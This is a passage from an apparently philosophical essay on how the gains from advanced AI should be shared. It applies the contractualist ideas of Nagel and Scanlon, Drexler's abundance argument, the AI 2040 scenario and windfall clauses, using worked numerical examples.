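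Even if the owner doesn't deserve a fortune, it doesn't follow that everyone should have an equal share of it. As Parfit says, showing that the fortune is undeserved only removes one objection to redistribution, and a utilitarian could accept that and still divide the money unequally. Some deontic egalitarians, who think only that *we* must distribute fairly, might even leave the fortune alone. Parfit imagines a gust of wind scattering goods that we were about to share out equally. These egalitarians would have no reason to collect the goods and start again. AI income differs because patent, company and property law largely determine who receives it.

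One argument for equal shares is that millions of people helped to create the technology and nobody can measure who contributed more. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) notes that some schemes already pay people for their data, including one that the health data company Datavant runs for patients who choose to take part, but that they don't yet work for the huge datasets behind the largest models.

A right based on contribution excludes people who contributed nothing. Parfit makes this point about views that give equal shares to everyone who helped produce something, since they leave out children, future generations and people too disabled to take part. If 30 of the hundred people had never written anything that an AI company used, the other 70 could divide the $72 million gain among themselves and take about $1.03 million each. The 30 could reasonably reject that division. *When Do AI Gains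 Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) counts a wider range of contributors, including users, supply chains and communities that provide energy or natural resources, but a newborn child still wouldn't qualify. The contribution argument is therefore more useful for rebutting the owner's claim to everything than for deciding who else should be paid.

### Unequal needs and private lives

Equal incomes don't give people equally good lives. Suppose five of the hundred people each need care that costs $200,000 a year. Paying for that care before dividing the $72 million would lower everyone's share by only $10,000, from $720,000 to $710,000. The five could reasonably reject a plan that didn't cover their care, because covering it would cost the others so little. Scanlon, too, denies that there is a single answer to what people should have equal amounts of. A government that owes its citizens health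 care doesn't treat them equally if it sends everyone the same cheque and leaves the sick to pay their own bills.

In Nagel's theory, people may also give some priority to their own lives, so the owner could refuse a sacrifice that was too large. Equal gains would require only a small sacrifice. The owner would have between $1.42 million and $1.72 million a year, more than without AI, and could still afford their home, their children's education and any project they had already begun. They would lose only the chance to become vastly richer. Equal incomes would require a larger sacrifice, since the owner would have less than before AI at either level of output.

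According to *Partial Equality*, Nagel also accepted that people's choices and efforts can justify some inequality. Equal gains allow this, because people can still earn more than their neighbours on top of their share. To keep incomes strictly equal, the government would have to take back whatever anyone earned by working longer than the rest.

The owner's objection grows stronger with time. Someone who has lived on $67 million a year for a decade will have hired staff, made promises and started long projects that depend on the money. This is another reason for a government to announce the rule early.

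### Status, control and unfair institutions

Scanlon's book separates objections to inequality from objections to poverty. According to *Review Of "Why Does Inequality Matter?" By T. Scanlon* (2018), the book doesn't rely on his contractualism. Its objections can still serve as reasons to reject a plan, although Scanlon doesn't use them that way.

Scanlon compares two societies where 99% of people have the same tolerable income. The remaining 1% are much poorer in the first society and much richer in the second. The usual statistical measure of inequality could be the same for both. In the first society, the poor may have to live with other people's contempt. In the second, the gap may hardly matter if the rich are a few entertainers or athletes with no special power. The inequality is serious if they own all the businesses where others have to work, or if their money dominates politics.

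The owner in the hundred-person example belongs in the second group. A worker on $550,000 isn't poor, so any remaining complaint about the owner's $12.7 million has to be about something like power or respect. Equal incomes might not resolve that complaint. Growiec and colleagues describe two ways to reach complete equality, which they call "fully automated luxury communism", after Bastani (2019). A government could give everyone an equal holding in the machines, or leave the machines with their present owners and tax the income from them at close to 100%. Incomes would be equal either way, but under the tax a few owners would still decide what the machines do.

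Those owners would also have reasons to hide their profits, move capital abroad and lobby for smaller payments. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect equal holdings to work better, though they call this speculative. They add that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate the holdings, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. Scanlon's view supports the same choice, since he thinks egalitarians should pay more attention to the institutions that produce unequal incomes than to taxing the results. Equal holdings would still need fair voting rules, since millions of small shareholders could easily lose control to whoever managed the fund.

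Some complaints would remain even if everyone had the same income. Scanlon objects to inequality of status, where people wrongly regard others as inferior, and a society could still look down on people who had never had a job. He also thinks that people should have a fair chance to develop the abilities that desirable positions require. Reserving a handful of jobs overseeing AI for the founders' relatives would be wrong even if the jobs paid nothing, so an equal dividend would not make up for it.

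### Which form of equality survives

Otsuka's work helps to choose between equal gains and equal incomes. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, gives weight both to the complaints of particular people and to the overall distribution, whoever occupies each place in it. The 2025 paper on reciprocity compares complaints on three things: how well the worst-off person does under each plan, how much better off the person complaining could have been, and how far that person is behind others in the same society. Otsuka thinks the difference principle normally has the advantage on this basis, but the paper allows that the result could change if the worst off would lose very little and the better off would gain a great deal.

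That is the situation here if output stays at $80 million. Equal gains would give a worker $760,000 and the owner $1.72 million, while equal incomes would give each of them $800,000. The worker can point to all three considerations, but would have only 5% less under equal gains than under equal incomes. Choosing equal incomes over equal gains would cut the owner's income by more than half. On the logarithmic measure, the worker's complaint against equal gains is 0.05 and the owner's complaint against equal incomes is 0.77, so the measure clearly favors equal gains.

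Equal incomes would have a stronger case if the incomes people had before AI were unjust. A worker who was poor because of discrimination could reasonably ask why a new plan should preserve its effects. But the problem would shrink over time. The owner has 25 times a worker's income without AI but only 2.3 times as much with equal gains, and if the gains doubled, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. Compensating people directly for discrimination would also be more precise than making all incomes equal.

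Equal gains are harder to defend against the difference principle. With output at $80 million, all 99 people other than the owner would have more than under any of the six original arrangements, but the owner would have $1.72 million instead of $12.7 million under the difference principle. If we judge complaints by loss of welfare alone, the owner's is stronger unless η, the rate at which extra income loses value, is at least 2. For equal incomes, η would have to be about 2.8. Taking into account who is already better off, as Otsuka does, favours the workers, because the difference principle would leave them $210,000 a year worse off so that someone far richer could have another $11 million.

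The better form of full equality is therefore to share the gains equally after paying for investment, special needs and a limited reward for the people who took the risks. Equal gains are not acceptable while AI depends on private investors, because workers themselves could object to ending up poorer. Once output no longer depends on large private rewards, the main people left to persuade are owners and early investors. Otsuka argues in *Fair Terms of Social Cooperation Among Equals* that young workers who don't know how long they will live, or how well their investments will do, have good reason to join a collective pension and share those risks. The same reasoning could give owners and early investors a reason to accept equal gains, but only while people can't yet tell whether AI will make them rich.

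The workers would also have to justify their share to people outside their own society. If all 2,500 people in the example's wider world shared the gains, a worker would have $68,800 instead of $760,000. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* warns that a country's ability to tax an AI company doesn't give it the only legitimate claim to the profits. If a worker tells the owner that nobody deserves a fortune from AI, someone living on $2 a day could make the same argument to the worker.

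## What to do when every plan can be rejected

Someone living on $2 a day could reject a plan that excluded them, and a worker could reject a plan that included that person if it meant dropping from $760,000 to $68,800. On Nagel's view, both rejections might be reasonable. If so, no plan would be legitimate, and people would need some other basis for choosing one.

### Nagel's argument, step by step

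The argument in *Equality and Partiality* runs roughly as follows:

1. A political system is legitimate only if nobody living under it could reasonably reject it.
2. People can reasonably reject a system that gives their interests too little weight, so the poor can refuse anything below some minimum.
3. People can also reasonably reject a system that demands too much of them for the sake of others, so the rich can refuse to give up more than some maximum.
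4. Neither limit moves just because the other side would otherwise have a complaint.
5. In a very unequal society, bringing the poor up to their minimum costs more than the rich can be required to give up.
6. Somebody can therefore reasonably reject every available system, and none is legitimate.

In the hundred-person example, suppose again that the owner can refuse to give up more than half of $67 million. If the owner alone pays and output doesn't fall, the other half brings each worker to about $439,000. If workers can reasonably insist on more than that, the result is a deadlock. A deadlock becomes much more likely if the 2,400 people elsewhere in the example's world have a claim too. The same money then comes to $13,500 each, which leaves each worker with $33,500, less than they earned before AI.

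Libertarians such as Nozick deny premise 2 because they think the poor have no claim on what other people own. Daniel Cohen reports Nagel's reply that a system of property rights must also be justified by its effects on the people who live under it. *Equality in Law and Philosophy* argues that equality is either an empty idea or a mistaken value. But premise 2 requires only that the interests of the poor count for enough to justify some minimum, not equality.

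Waldron's case for a floor denies premise 5 without disputing premise 2. If the floor is set at a decent life, a rich society can provide it cheaply. Nagel thought the worse off could still reasonably reject such a floor, since the better off would be keeping large benefits at their expense. G. A. Cohen remarks that readers to Nagel's right will wonder why he is so certain. Whether Nagel is right matters a great deal, because a $60,000 floor would take less than 5% of the owner's income and cause no deadlock.

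A strict utilitarian denies premise 3 and holds that an owner's attachment to their own life gives them no right to refuse a sacrifice that does more good elsewhere. Nagel accepted the premise partly because he thought an ideal nobody can live by isn't a serious political proposal. In *Egalitarianism*, a chapter of the same book, Nagel (1991) defends a strong ideal of equality but doubts whether people could be motivated to live by it.

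Premise 3 has another weakness. An owner can only "give up" income relative to some starting point. Under Nagel's doctrine of "negative responsibility", existing incomes have no special standing as that starting point, because governments must justify leaving them alone as well as changing them. Nagel could reply that people build their lives around what they have, but that is a much better reason to protect an existing fortune than one that AI hasn't produced yet.

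Premise 4 is false under Scanlon's test. A complaint against a plan fails if every alternative would burden someone else at least as heavily, so there is normally some plan that no one can reasonably reject. The drawback is that we may have to tell an owner who faces an enormous sacrifice that refusing it is unreasonable.

Daniel Cohen objects that Nagel looks almost entirely at external goods, which are resources that a government can transfer between people. Class, race and gender also affect internal goods such as self-esteem and self-discipline, which a government can't transfer. Cohen adds the communitarian complaint that we can't design fair institutions without first asking what sort of people we want to be. If that is right, the limits in premises 2 and 3 aren't fixed, because a different society would raise people who expect different things. Nagel partly agreed. He hoped that people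 who accepted negative responsibility would see their own good fortune as partly the result of policy and would support more redistribution. But he also thought that democratic politics encourages people to treat public institutions as a means to private ends, so this change is unlikely to come soon.

### Drexler's case for abundance

If AI creates enough wealth, premise 5 might stop being true. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the best-known argument of this kind, though it is about conflict rather than legitimacy. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) looks for futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

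Suppose two parties each own half of the world's resources, and welfare is logarithmic. If resources grow by 50% and the parties still share equally, each gains ln 1.5 = 0.41. A party that took nine tenths would gain 0.99 and the other would lose 1.20, so both have a strong reason to fight over the split. If resources instead grow a thousandfold, an equal split gives each party a gain of ln 1000 = 6.9. Even a party that owned everything today would gain ln 500 = 6.2 by accepting half. Raising a share from half to nine tenths adds only ln 1.8 = 0.59, and trying to take that much could start a conflict in which both parties lose the whole gain. Drexler concludes that each does best by aiming for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others.

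However, the extra 0.59 stays the same no matter how much resources grow. Growth only raises what a greedy party puts at risk. The table shows the highest chance of conflict at which grabbing nine tenths would still be worth trying, assuming that a conflict leaves both parties with what they have today.

| What the party values | Resources grow 50% | Resources grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Income, with η = 2 | 47% | 0.04% |
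| Income, with logarithmic welfare | 59% | 8% |
| Resources, each unit as good as the last | 71% | 44% |
| Mainly its share of the total (90% of the weight) | 94% | 46% |

The first row may be closer to how most people feel than the second. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler's later AI Prospects article of the same title, points out that someone on $100,000 a year would usually care far more about reaching $200,000 than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. The logarithm treats both doublings as equal. So Drexler's argument is stronger than his model suggests, at least for people who mostly want things for themselves.

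According to the article, the argument also works only if people treat the whole expansion as a single decision. If growth arrives 50% at a time and nobody looks further ahead, the parties remain in the left-hand column. The argument also depends on it being dangerous to try to keep everything. An AI owner with secure legal title and a loyal police force can do so without a fight, so even thousandfold growth gives them no selfish reason to share.

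Nagel asked what people can reasonably refuse, even if they wouldn't fight over it. By that standard, the effect of growth depends on whether the workers' minimum is a fixed amount or a fraction of average income. Bringing every worker in the example up to $500,000 takes 57% of the owner's income, which is over the limit of half. If every income were ten times larger, it would take less than 4%, and the deadlock would end. But $500,000 is also 62.5% of the current average income. If workers can reasonably insist on that fraction, the owner has to give up 57% however rich the society gets.

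A worker who already had $4 million a year would find it hard to explain why they needed $5 million. Abundance therefore removes the deadlock over living standards, but not a deadlock over anything that depends on people's shares.

### When everyone can support progress

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, ask when workers and innovators would all support a new technology. If redistribution is cheap enough and the government actually carries it out, everyone can end up better off, and support can be unanimous. But if moving money from innovators to workers destroys too much output, some workers may lose whatever the government does, and it is rational for them to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz think it was also rational for the Luddites, English textile workers in the early nineteenth century,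 to resist machines, since nobody adequately compensated them.

In the hundred-person example, everyone can gain unless redistribution is extremely wasteful. Unshared AI costs the workers $1.6 million in total and brings the owner an extra $66 million, so the owner could restore the workers' old pay even if 97 cents of every dollar were lost in the transfer. Paying each worker $500,000 leaves much less room for waste, because if half of every dollar were lost, it would cost $76.8 million, which is more than the owner has.

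So getting everyone to prefer AI to no AI is far easier than getting everyone to support one way of sharing the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz recognise this and compare the problem to the ultimatum game. In this experiment, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often turn down offers they consider unfair, even though accepting would make them richer. Workers could likewise reject a plan that leaves them slightly better off than before AI.

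Even cheap redistribution may not be enough if other markets work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming improvements around the start of the twentieth century, which made crop prices collapse. Farmers whose land had lost its value couldn't borrow enough to move to the cities. They also bought fewer manufactured goods, which hurt city workers.

The result also concerns broad groups rather than individuals. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that strict Pareto improvements become very hard to find if we count every person, because even a successful innovation ruins some competitor. They set this problem aside, which is reasonable when the aim is to predict politics, but a contractualist has to answer the ruined competitor. That competitor's complaint is weak if everyone benefits from living under rules that allow competition and provide a safety net.

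### What growth can't make more of

A positional good is something whose value depends on how much of it you have compared with other people. Rank is the purest case, since only one person can be the richest. Drexler's talk treats positional goods as a manageable problem, because AI could end poverty and leave the order of wealth unchanged. In its example, billionaires would build starships while the poorest people had orbital spacecraft. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks people who would spend the last years before superintelligence trying to own a bigger moon than everyone else.

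A contractualist can mostly agree with the mockery. Wanting to be ahead of other people is a weak reason for imposing burdens on them, even when the person who wants it is poor. A complaint about low rank becomes serious when the rank deprives someone of something else, such as a home near their family or a say in how they are governed.

Political power is harder to deal with than rank. The AI Prospects article concedes that people who value having power over others remain a problem. It suggests that defensive technology could let people with few resources live safely beside people with many, but leaves the details for later work. Growth could also make the problem worse. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that the solar system contains unclaimed resources that could supply perhaps a billion times the solar energy reaching Earth. A country or company that seized them first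 could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority, leaving everyone else at its mercy even if they were far richer than they are now.

Land and raw materials also stay scarce. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance is still finite, so there has to be some way to decide who gets what. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, once machines can fully replace workers, growth is eventually limited by whatever nobody can make more of, and the owners of that scarce resource collect all the gains. If that resource is land, a government could tax it and redistribute the gains without lowering output, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a much worse possibility, in which superintelligent beings claim more and more of the scarce resources until ordinary people can't afford to live.

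Some people have aims that can never be fully satisfied. Someone who wants comfort will eventually have enough, but someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible can use a second galaxy as fully as the first. For people like this, shown in the third row of the table, a grab is worth a 44% risk of conflict even with thousandfold growth. Trade could help if their aims differ. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a hypothetical deal in which two people in distant galaxies each agree to run something the other values. It also explains that such deals are fragile because news of a broken promise could take two million years to arrive.

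### Permanent shares in AI 2040

These disagreements became concrete in July 2026, when AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the scenario, thinks AI on this scale would produce a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone.

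The epilogue is the part most relevant to Nagel's problem. In it, people get permanent property in space and can sell their claims. Anyone who is rich on Earth can therefore buy other people's galaxies, and differences in wealth from before superintelligence could last as long as the galaxies do. Even the poorest people would be rich by today's standards. But if how long people live ultimately depends on how much energy they have, someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, which is a more serious complaint than owning less property.

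How much this matters depends partly on how many people would sell. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, since each person would hold about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The dividend would also make desperate sales less likely. But when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up in control of the companies. Governments could prevent a repeat by forbidding the sale of some or all of each person's claim, but this would also block trades that both sides want.

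The reader who doubted that many people would sell also objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fanatics. The defence was that the scenario bans slavery and torture everywhere, and that mutual toleration has worked better than most ways of settling religious conflicts. Toleration is a good model for people who want to live differently in separate places, but it helps less with dividing up those places, because a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else.

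Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* calculates how little redistribution would keep people who own nothing as well off as they are today. It would take 1% of all wealth after hundredfold growth and 0.0001% after millionfold growth, while the US government now redistributes about 25% of income. These figures are reassuring about poverty, but Korinek and Stiglitz use the standard of being as well off as today to ask whether progress is acceptable at all. People who are no worse off can still have a strong complaint about how the gains are divided. The post also says that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

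Others doubt that the question will come up in this form. *On Owning Galaxies* describes the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy galaxies as a failure of imagination. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic about existing institutions. It argues that although Marx predicted industrial capitalism would end in crisis, in liberal countries wages rose, inequality fell and power spread more widely. Korinek and Stiglitz give a reason to doubt that this will happen again. Industrial innovators had an interest in public education because they needed skilled workers, but the owners of sufficiently capable machines wouldn't need them.

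The size of the gaps between people's shares in *AI 2040* is easier to defend than their permanence. Someone born in the year 3000 could ask why the fortunes of the 2030s should settle how much of the universe is open to them, and telling them they are very rich wouldn't answer the question. Permanent shares also give people a reason to grab as much as they can before the division, just when they most need to cooperate on safety. The scenario's supplement on space recognises this danger and considers releasing a tenth of the resources at first, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. This would be much easier to justify to people not yet born.

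### Proceeding without unanimity

If no plan passes Nagel's test, a society still has to choose one, since leaving the gains with the owner is also a plan. It could start by choosing the plan that comes closest to passing. If each worker can insist on $500,000 and the owner on keeping $33.5 million, all six arrangements still fail, but the windfall clause comes closest, leaving the workers 19% short of what they can insist on and the owner with slightly more than he can. With output at $80 million, the government could come closer by paying each worker about $467,000 and leaving the owner $31.3 million, which puts both sides 7% short. A contractualist who gives priority to the worse off would instead pay the workers their full $500,000 and leave the owner 15% short.

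Nagel took a similar approach in practice. He thought that no existing system was legitimate, but he favoured a high social minimum and fair equality of opportunity, and said that complaints that these weren't enough should wait until they were secure. People who disagree about the ideal can often support such a step. *Partial Equality* notes that the present gap between the world's rich and poor is wrong under utilitarianism, the difference principle and even modest principles of equal opportunity.

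Daniel Cohen explains that in Nagel's theory, people have a reason to cooperate willingly with a system if nobody could reasonably reject it. But the least objectionable plan doesn't give that reason to someone who can reasonably reject it. They may have other reasons to obey, such as wanting to avoid disorder, but those would apply almost as well under a worse plan.

The method also rewards exaggeration. If the owner convinced everyone that $50 million was the least they could reasonably accept, a plan that left both sides equally short would pay each worker only $381,000. Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, reduces the incentive to exaggerate. Each side proposes a complete settlement, and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it, so an extreme proposal is likely to lose.

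Making the plan temporary weakens everyone's complaint, because someone who dislikes the terms has less to object to if they last ten years than if they last forever. It could also reduce owners' objections. Astral Codex Ten imagines a gradual move to a post-scarcity economy in which the wealthy keep their relative status for a generation or two, so that they don't feel robbed. Forethought similarly wants people to adopt rules for space only after careful reflection and to be able to revise them.

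The terms that apply after a plan expires matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a worker receives $407,000 a year under the windfall clause for ten years, saves nothing, and then has $20,000 a year for thirty years because nobody renews the clause. With logarithmic welfare, the worker is about as well off over those forty years as on a steady $42,500 a year, barely more than they earned before AI. Korinek and Stiglitz think workers would rightly distrust innovators who promise to help once they are rich enough. A temporary plan should therefore be followed by terms that favour the workers, such as the difference principle, so that it is up to the owner to seek a new agreement.

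The remaining option is a fair procedure for choosing a plan. Nagel applied his test to institutions instead of individual decisions, whereas the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff required each person's consent to every decision and concluded that no government could have legitimate authority. People who can't agree on a tax rate might still agree on how to set one. But they can reasonably reject a procedure too, if it might produce results that nobody should have to accept. In the example, 80 workers could outvote the owner on anything, and an owner who controlled the news could outmanoeuvre the workers. A vote would need limits on what the workers could impose and on how the owner could use the news, and setting those limits would reopen part of the original dispute.

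Tossing a coin between the workers' favourite plan and the owner's would give both sides an equal chance, but the losing side would have to live under the plan it could reject. A compromise is usually better for dividing income. Lotteries make more sense for things that can't be divided, such as a particular piece of land or a seat on the board of a public fund.

Any of these procedures would also have to include the 2,400 people outside the example's society, and no existing institution gives such people much say. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, thought that global justice would probably have to begin with effective but illegitimate international institutions, and that people could later demand democratic control over them.

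## Testing a windfall clause

Nick Bostrom suggested windfall clauses in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a way to apply his common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A firm would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above that equally among all of humanity. States could make a similar promise, for instance to share any income beyond 90% of the world's total. Bostrom thought companies could adopt the principle voluntarily at first and governments could later write it into laws and treaties.

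### How much a firm would pay

In 2020, O’Keefe and colleagues developed the idea into a proposal for a binding contract. Instead of a fixed ceiling, they used brackets like those of an income tax. The brackets depend on the firm's pre-tax profits as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. They offered these rates as an illustration:

| Part of the firm's profits, as a share of world output | Share the firm gives away |
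|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so a firm always keeps more by earning more. The 1% rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It would let everyone practise with small sums and give a court evidence that the firm meant to be bound. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output.

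Their worked example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, just under 10% of its profits. Divided equally among the roughly 10 billion people alive by then, it would give each person about $50 a year.

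Bostrom's version, with a ceiling of a trillion dollars, would give each person $400. Even a clause that took the entire $5 trillion would give each person only $500. The payment is small partly because the rates are low, but mostly because one company's profit is being divided among everyone in the world.

The clause looked much more generous in the hundred-person example because the owner's profits are 84% of all output. If we treat that society as the whole world, most of the profits fall in the 50% bracket. The owner gives away $30.9 million, or 46% of their income, and each worker receives $387,000. The next table applies the same schedule to the world of 2060.

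| Firm's profits, as a share of world output | Share of profits given away | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | $2 |
| 1.9% (the $5 trillion example) | 9.8% | $49 |
| 10% | 18% | $485 |
| 84% | 46% | $10,400 |

In the third case, the firm would give away 18% of its profits. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024) criticises the schedule for taking only about 1.81% of profits, but that figure is the payment as a share of world output. Even so, 18% is less than many companies pay in tax.

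### When the clause pays nothing

The schedule applies to each firm separately, so the number of firms matters as much as the size of the profits. Suppose AI still halves the workers' pay in the hundred-person example and still produces $67 million in profits, but several firms split those profits equally.

| Number of firms | Total given away | Each worker's income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.9 million | $407,000 |
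| 10 | $11.9 million | $168,000 |
| 100 | $590,000 | $27,400 |
| 1,000 | Nothing | $20,000 |

With a hundred firms, the workers end up poorer than they were without AI, even if every firm signs the clause and keeps to it. The same is true if one person owns all the firms, because the clause counts the profits of a company and its subsidiaries, not shareholders' income.

The profits could also go to companies that never signed, such as the hardware owners that end up with nearly all the income in Growiec and colleagues' model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation raises the returns to wealth while low wages stagnate. That can happen even if no firm dominates. The same paper cites evidence that larger American firms have gained most from investing in AI, but a firm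 can be very large and still earn far less than 1% of world output.

Governments might also break up or nationalise a dominant firm before it owed much. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that the US government broke up the Bell System, a telephone monopoly whose revenue peaked at under 2% of US output. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a firm acquired without anticompetitive conduct. Splitting up an AI monopoly might lower prices, but the table suggests that it would also lower payments under the clause.

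O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause covers only a narrow set of unlikely outcomes and that other policies would have to cover the rest. They describe it as a kind of "unemployability insurance". That description is too generous, because a worker who loses their job to AI can't know whether one firm, a hundred firms or a chip maker will end up with the money.

### What each person could object to

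In the $5 trillion example, a displaced worker has almost as strong a complaint against the clause as against sharing nothing, since $50 a year hardly changes an income of $20,000. Giving the money only to displaced workers would help, but $488 billion would replace $20,000 of lost pay for just 24 million of the world's more than three billion workers. So the clause fails the contractualist test if it is workers' only protection, though it could still be a useful addition to a guaranteed minimum income.

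If profits are as concentrated as in the hundred-person example, the worker's main concern is who else gets paid. Dividing the $30.9 million among all 2,500 people in the example's wider world would give each about $12,400. Each worker would then have about $32,400, less than the $40,000 they earned before AI.

The clause has a large advantage over a tax for poor people outside the developer's country, because governments spend most of their tax revenue on their own citizens. But how much these people gain depends on how the money is distributed, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave open. One possibility they raise is an equal share for every state, which in the 2060 example would give each of about 195 states $2.5 billion. That is about $250,000 for each person in Tuvalu and $1.50 for each person in India, a split that nobody in India would have to accept.

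Equal shares per person would be fairer, but someone living on $2 a day could still object. An extra $50 would raise their income by 7%. If the poorest billion people received the whole payment instead, each would get $488, raising the same person's income by two thirds. A comfortable person who missed out on $50 would have a much weaker complaint. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that every country might need to receive something for political reasons, perhaps in proportion to its population.

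Shareholders have little to complain about in this example, since the firm keeps 90% of its profits. If everyone gets an equal share of the payment, anyone whose shares earn less than $500 a year gets back more than the clause costs them. That protects many people who own a little of the firm through a pension. The clause is still crude, because it takes the same percentage from a pensioner's shares as from a billionaire's.

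A better objection, raised in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, is that the clause applies to profits before tax, so the clause and future taxes could together take more than 100% of a firm's profits. In the top bracket, a 55% tax and a 50% donation would cost the firm $1.05 for every extra dollar it earned. A shareholder could reasonably reject that, and it wouldn't help workers either, because the firm would have a reason to earn less. The shorter conference version of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues suggests relieving firms of their obligations if the combined burden passes a reasonable threshold.

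Other people may object to receiving the money as a gift. Downes, a Canadian researcher who writes about education and technology, argues that the benefits of AI properly belong to everyone because a whole culture produced it, partly by paying for education and literacy. On that view, the firm already owes the money. But O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as going beyond duty, which is part of its appeal to companies. In one version of their plan, a group might receive a grant only if it agrees to publicise its connection to the firm. Someone who thinks they are owed the money could reasonably refuse to do that.

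An episode from 1946 illustrates the problem with gifts. Union Minière, which had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the governor declined to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits. The Congolese people whom the money might have helped had no say in the offer or the refusal.

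*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) compares AI companies to people who exploit a shared resource, and predicts that the public will have to force them to return more than token amounts. It also considers the reply that the companies give a great deal back, including new mathematical results. Useful products weaken the complaint that the public gets nothing, but they don't address the objection of someone who wants to influence what the companies build.

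O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from AI but leaves control of the technology in private hands. They set aside the question of who should control advanced AI, but insist that the people who receive the money should have a say in how it is spent. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* goes further and calls for representation for the communities that contribute to AI, wherever they are.

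### Who hands out the money

In their existing promises, AI companies say little about who should benefit. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promising to benefit humanity, which could mean malaria nets, free chatbots or a cheque for every adult. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share*, report that nobody has settled who will choose the beneficiaries of the companies' 2026 plans to share equity.

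The appendix to the 2020 proposal sketches three ways to distribute the money. In the first, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health and economics would pay for the projects that raised global welfare most cheaply. They would live in different countries, need one another's approval for grants, and be barred from approving grants that mainly benefited their own country. Normally, only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, so the fund would give an independent party the right to sue.

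The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary, and trustees would have a legal duty to act in their interests. It could invest some of the money for people not yet born. It could also buy the AI firm, and the purchase would return some of the money to investors.

The AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI on problems such as disease and pollution, guided by the United Nations' development goals. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives would share control of the board that funded the teams.

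A contractualist should worry about the expert fund's aim of producing the most welfare per dollar. The fund would rightly put saving a child from malaria ahead of replacing a worker's salary. But it might also choose a tiny benefit for each of a million people over rescuing one person from ruin, and Scanlon's test excludes adding up benefits in that way. The trust treats each person as having their own claim, but sends as much to a millionaire as to someone who is hungry. The AI for Good Fund is the hardest to justify to the poor, because a village might need a well more than software. A trust that belonged to everyone but paid more to people with less would answer the strongest complaints.

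*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that in practice the firm's managers would control the donated money. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a firm that has to give away half its profits. The clause cuts their share of the profits from 10% to 5%, but it may let them direct another 50% towards causes they favour, including political ones. That could make them more powerful than they would be without the clause, and make rival executives more desperate to win the race to build advanced AI.

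One reader replied that all three sketches give the money to a body outside the firm. The post's author answered that no company known to have made this kind of promise had set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of influence over its design. A firm could avoid most of this problem by naming the beneficiaries in the contract it signs.

### Enforcing a promise against a very rich firm

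By the time a firm owed anything significant under the clause, it would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. Jan Leike (2020), in *jan leike on the windfall clause*, imagines a firm with yearly profits of $11 trillion that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. If drafting the contract had cost $10 million, the firm could spend a million times as much to get out of it. Leike doubts that any court has dealt with such a mismatch. In the 1990s, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who had about £30,000 and represented themselves. The campaigners lost, even though McDonald's outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

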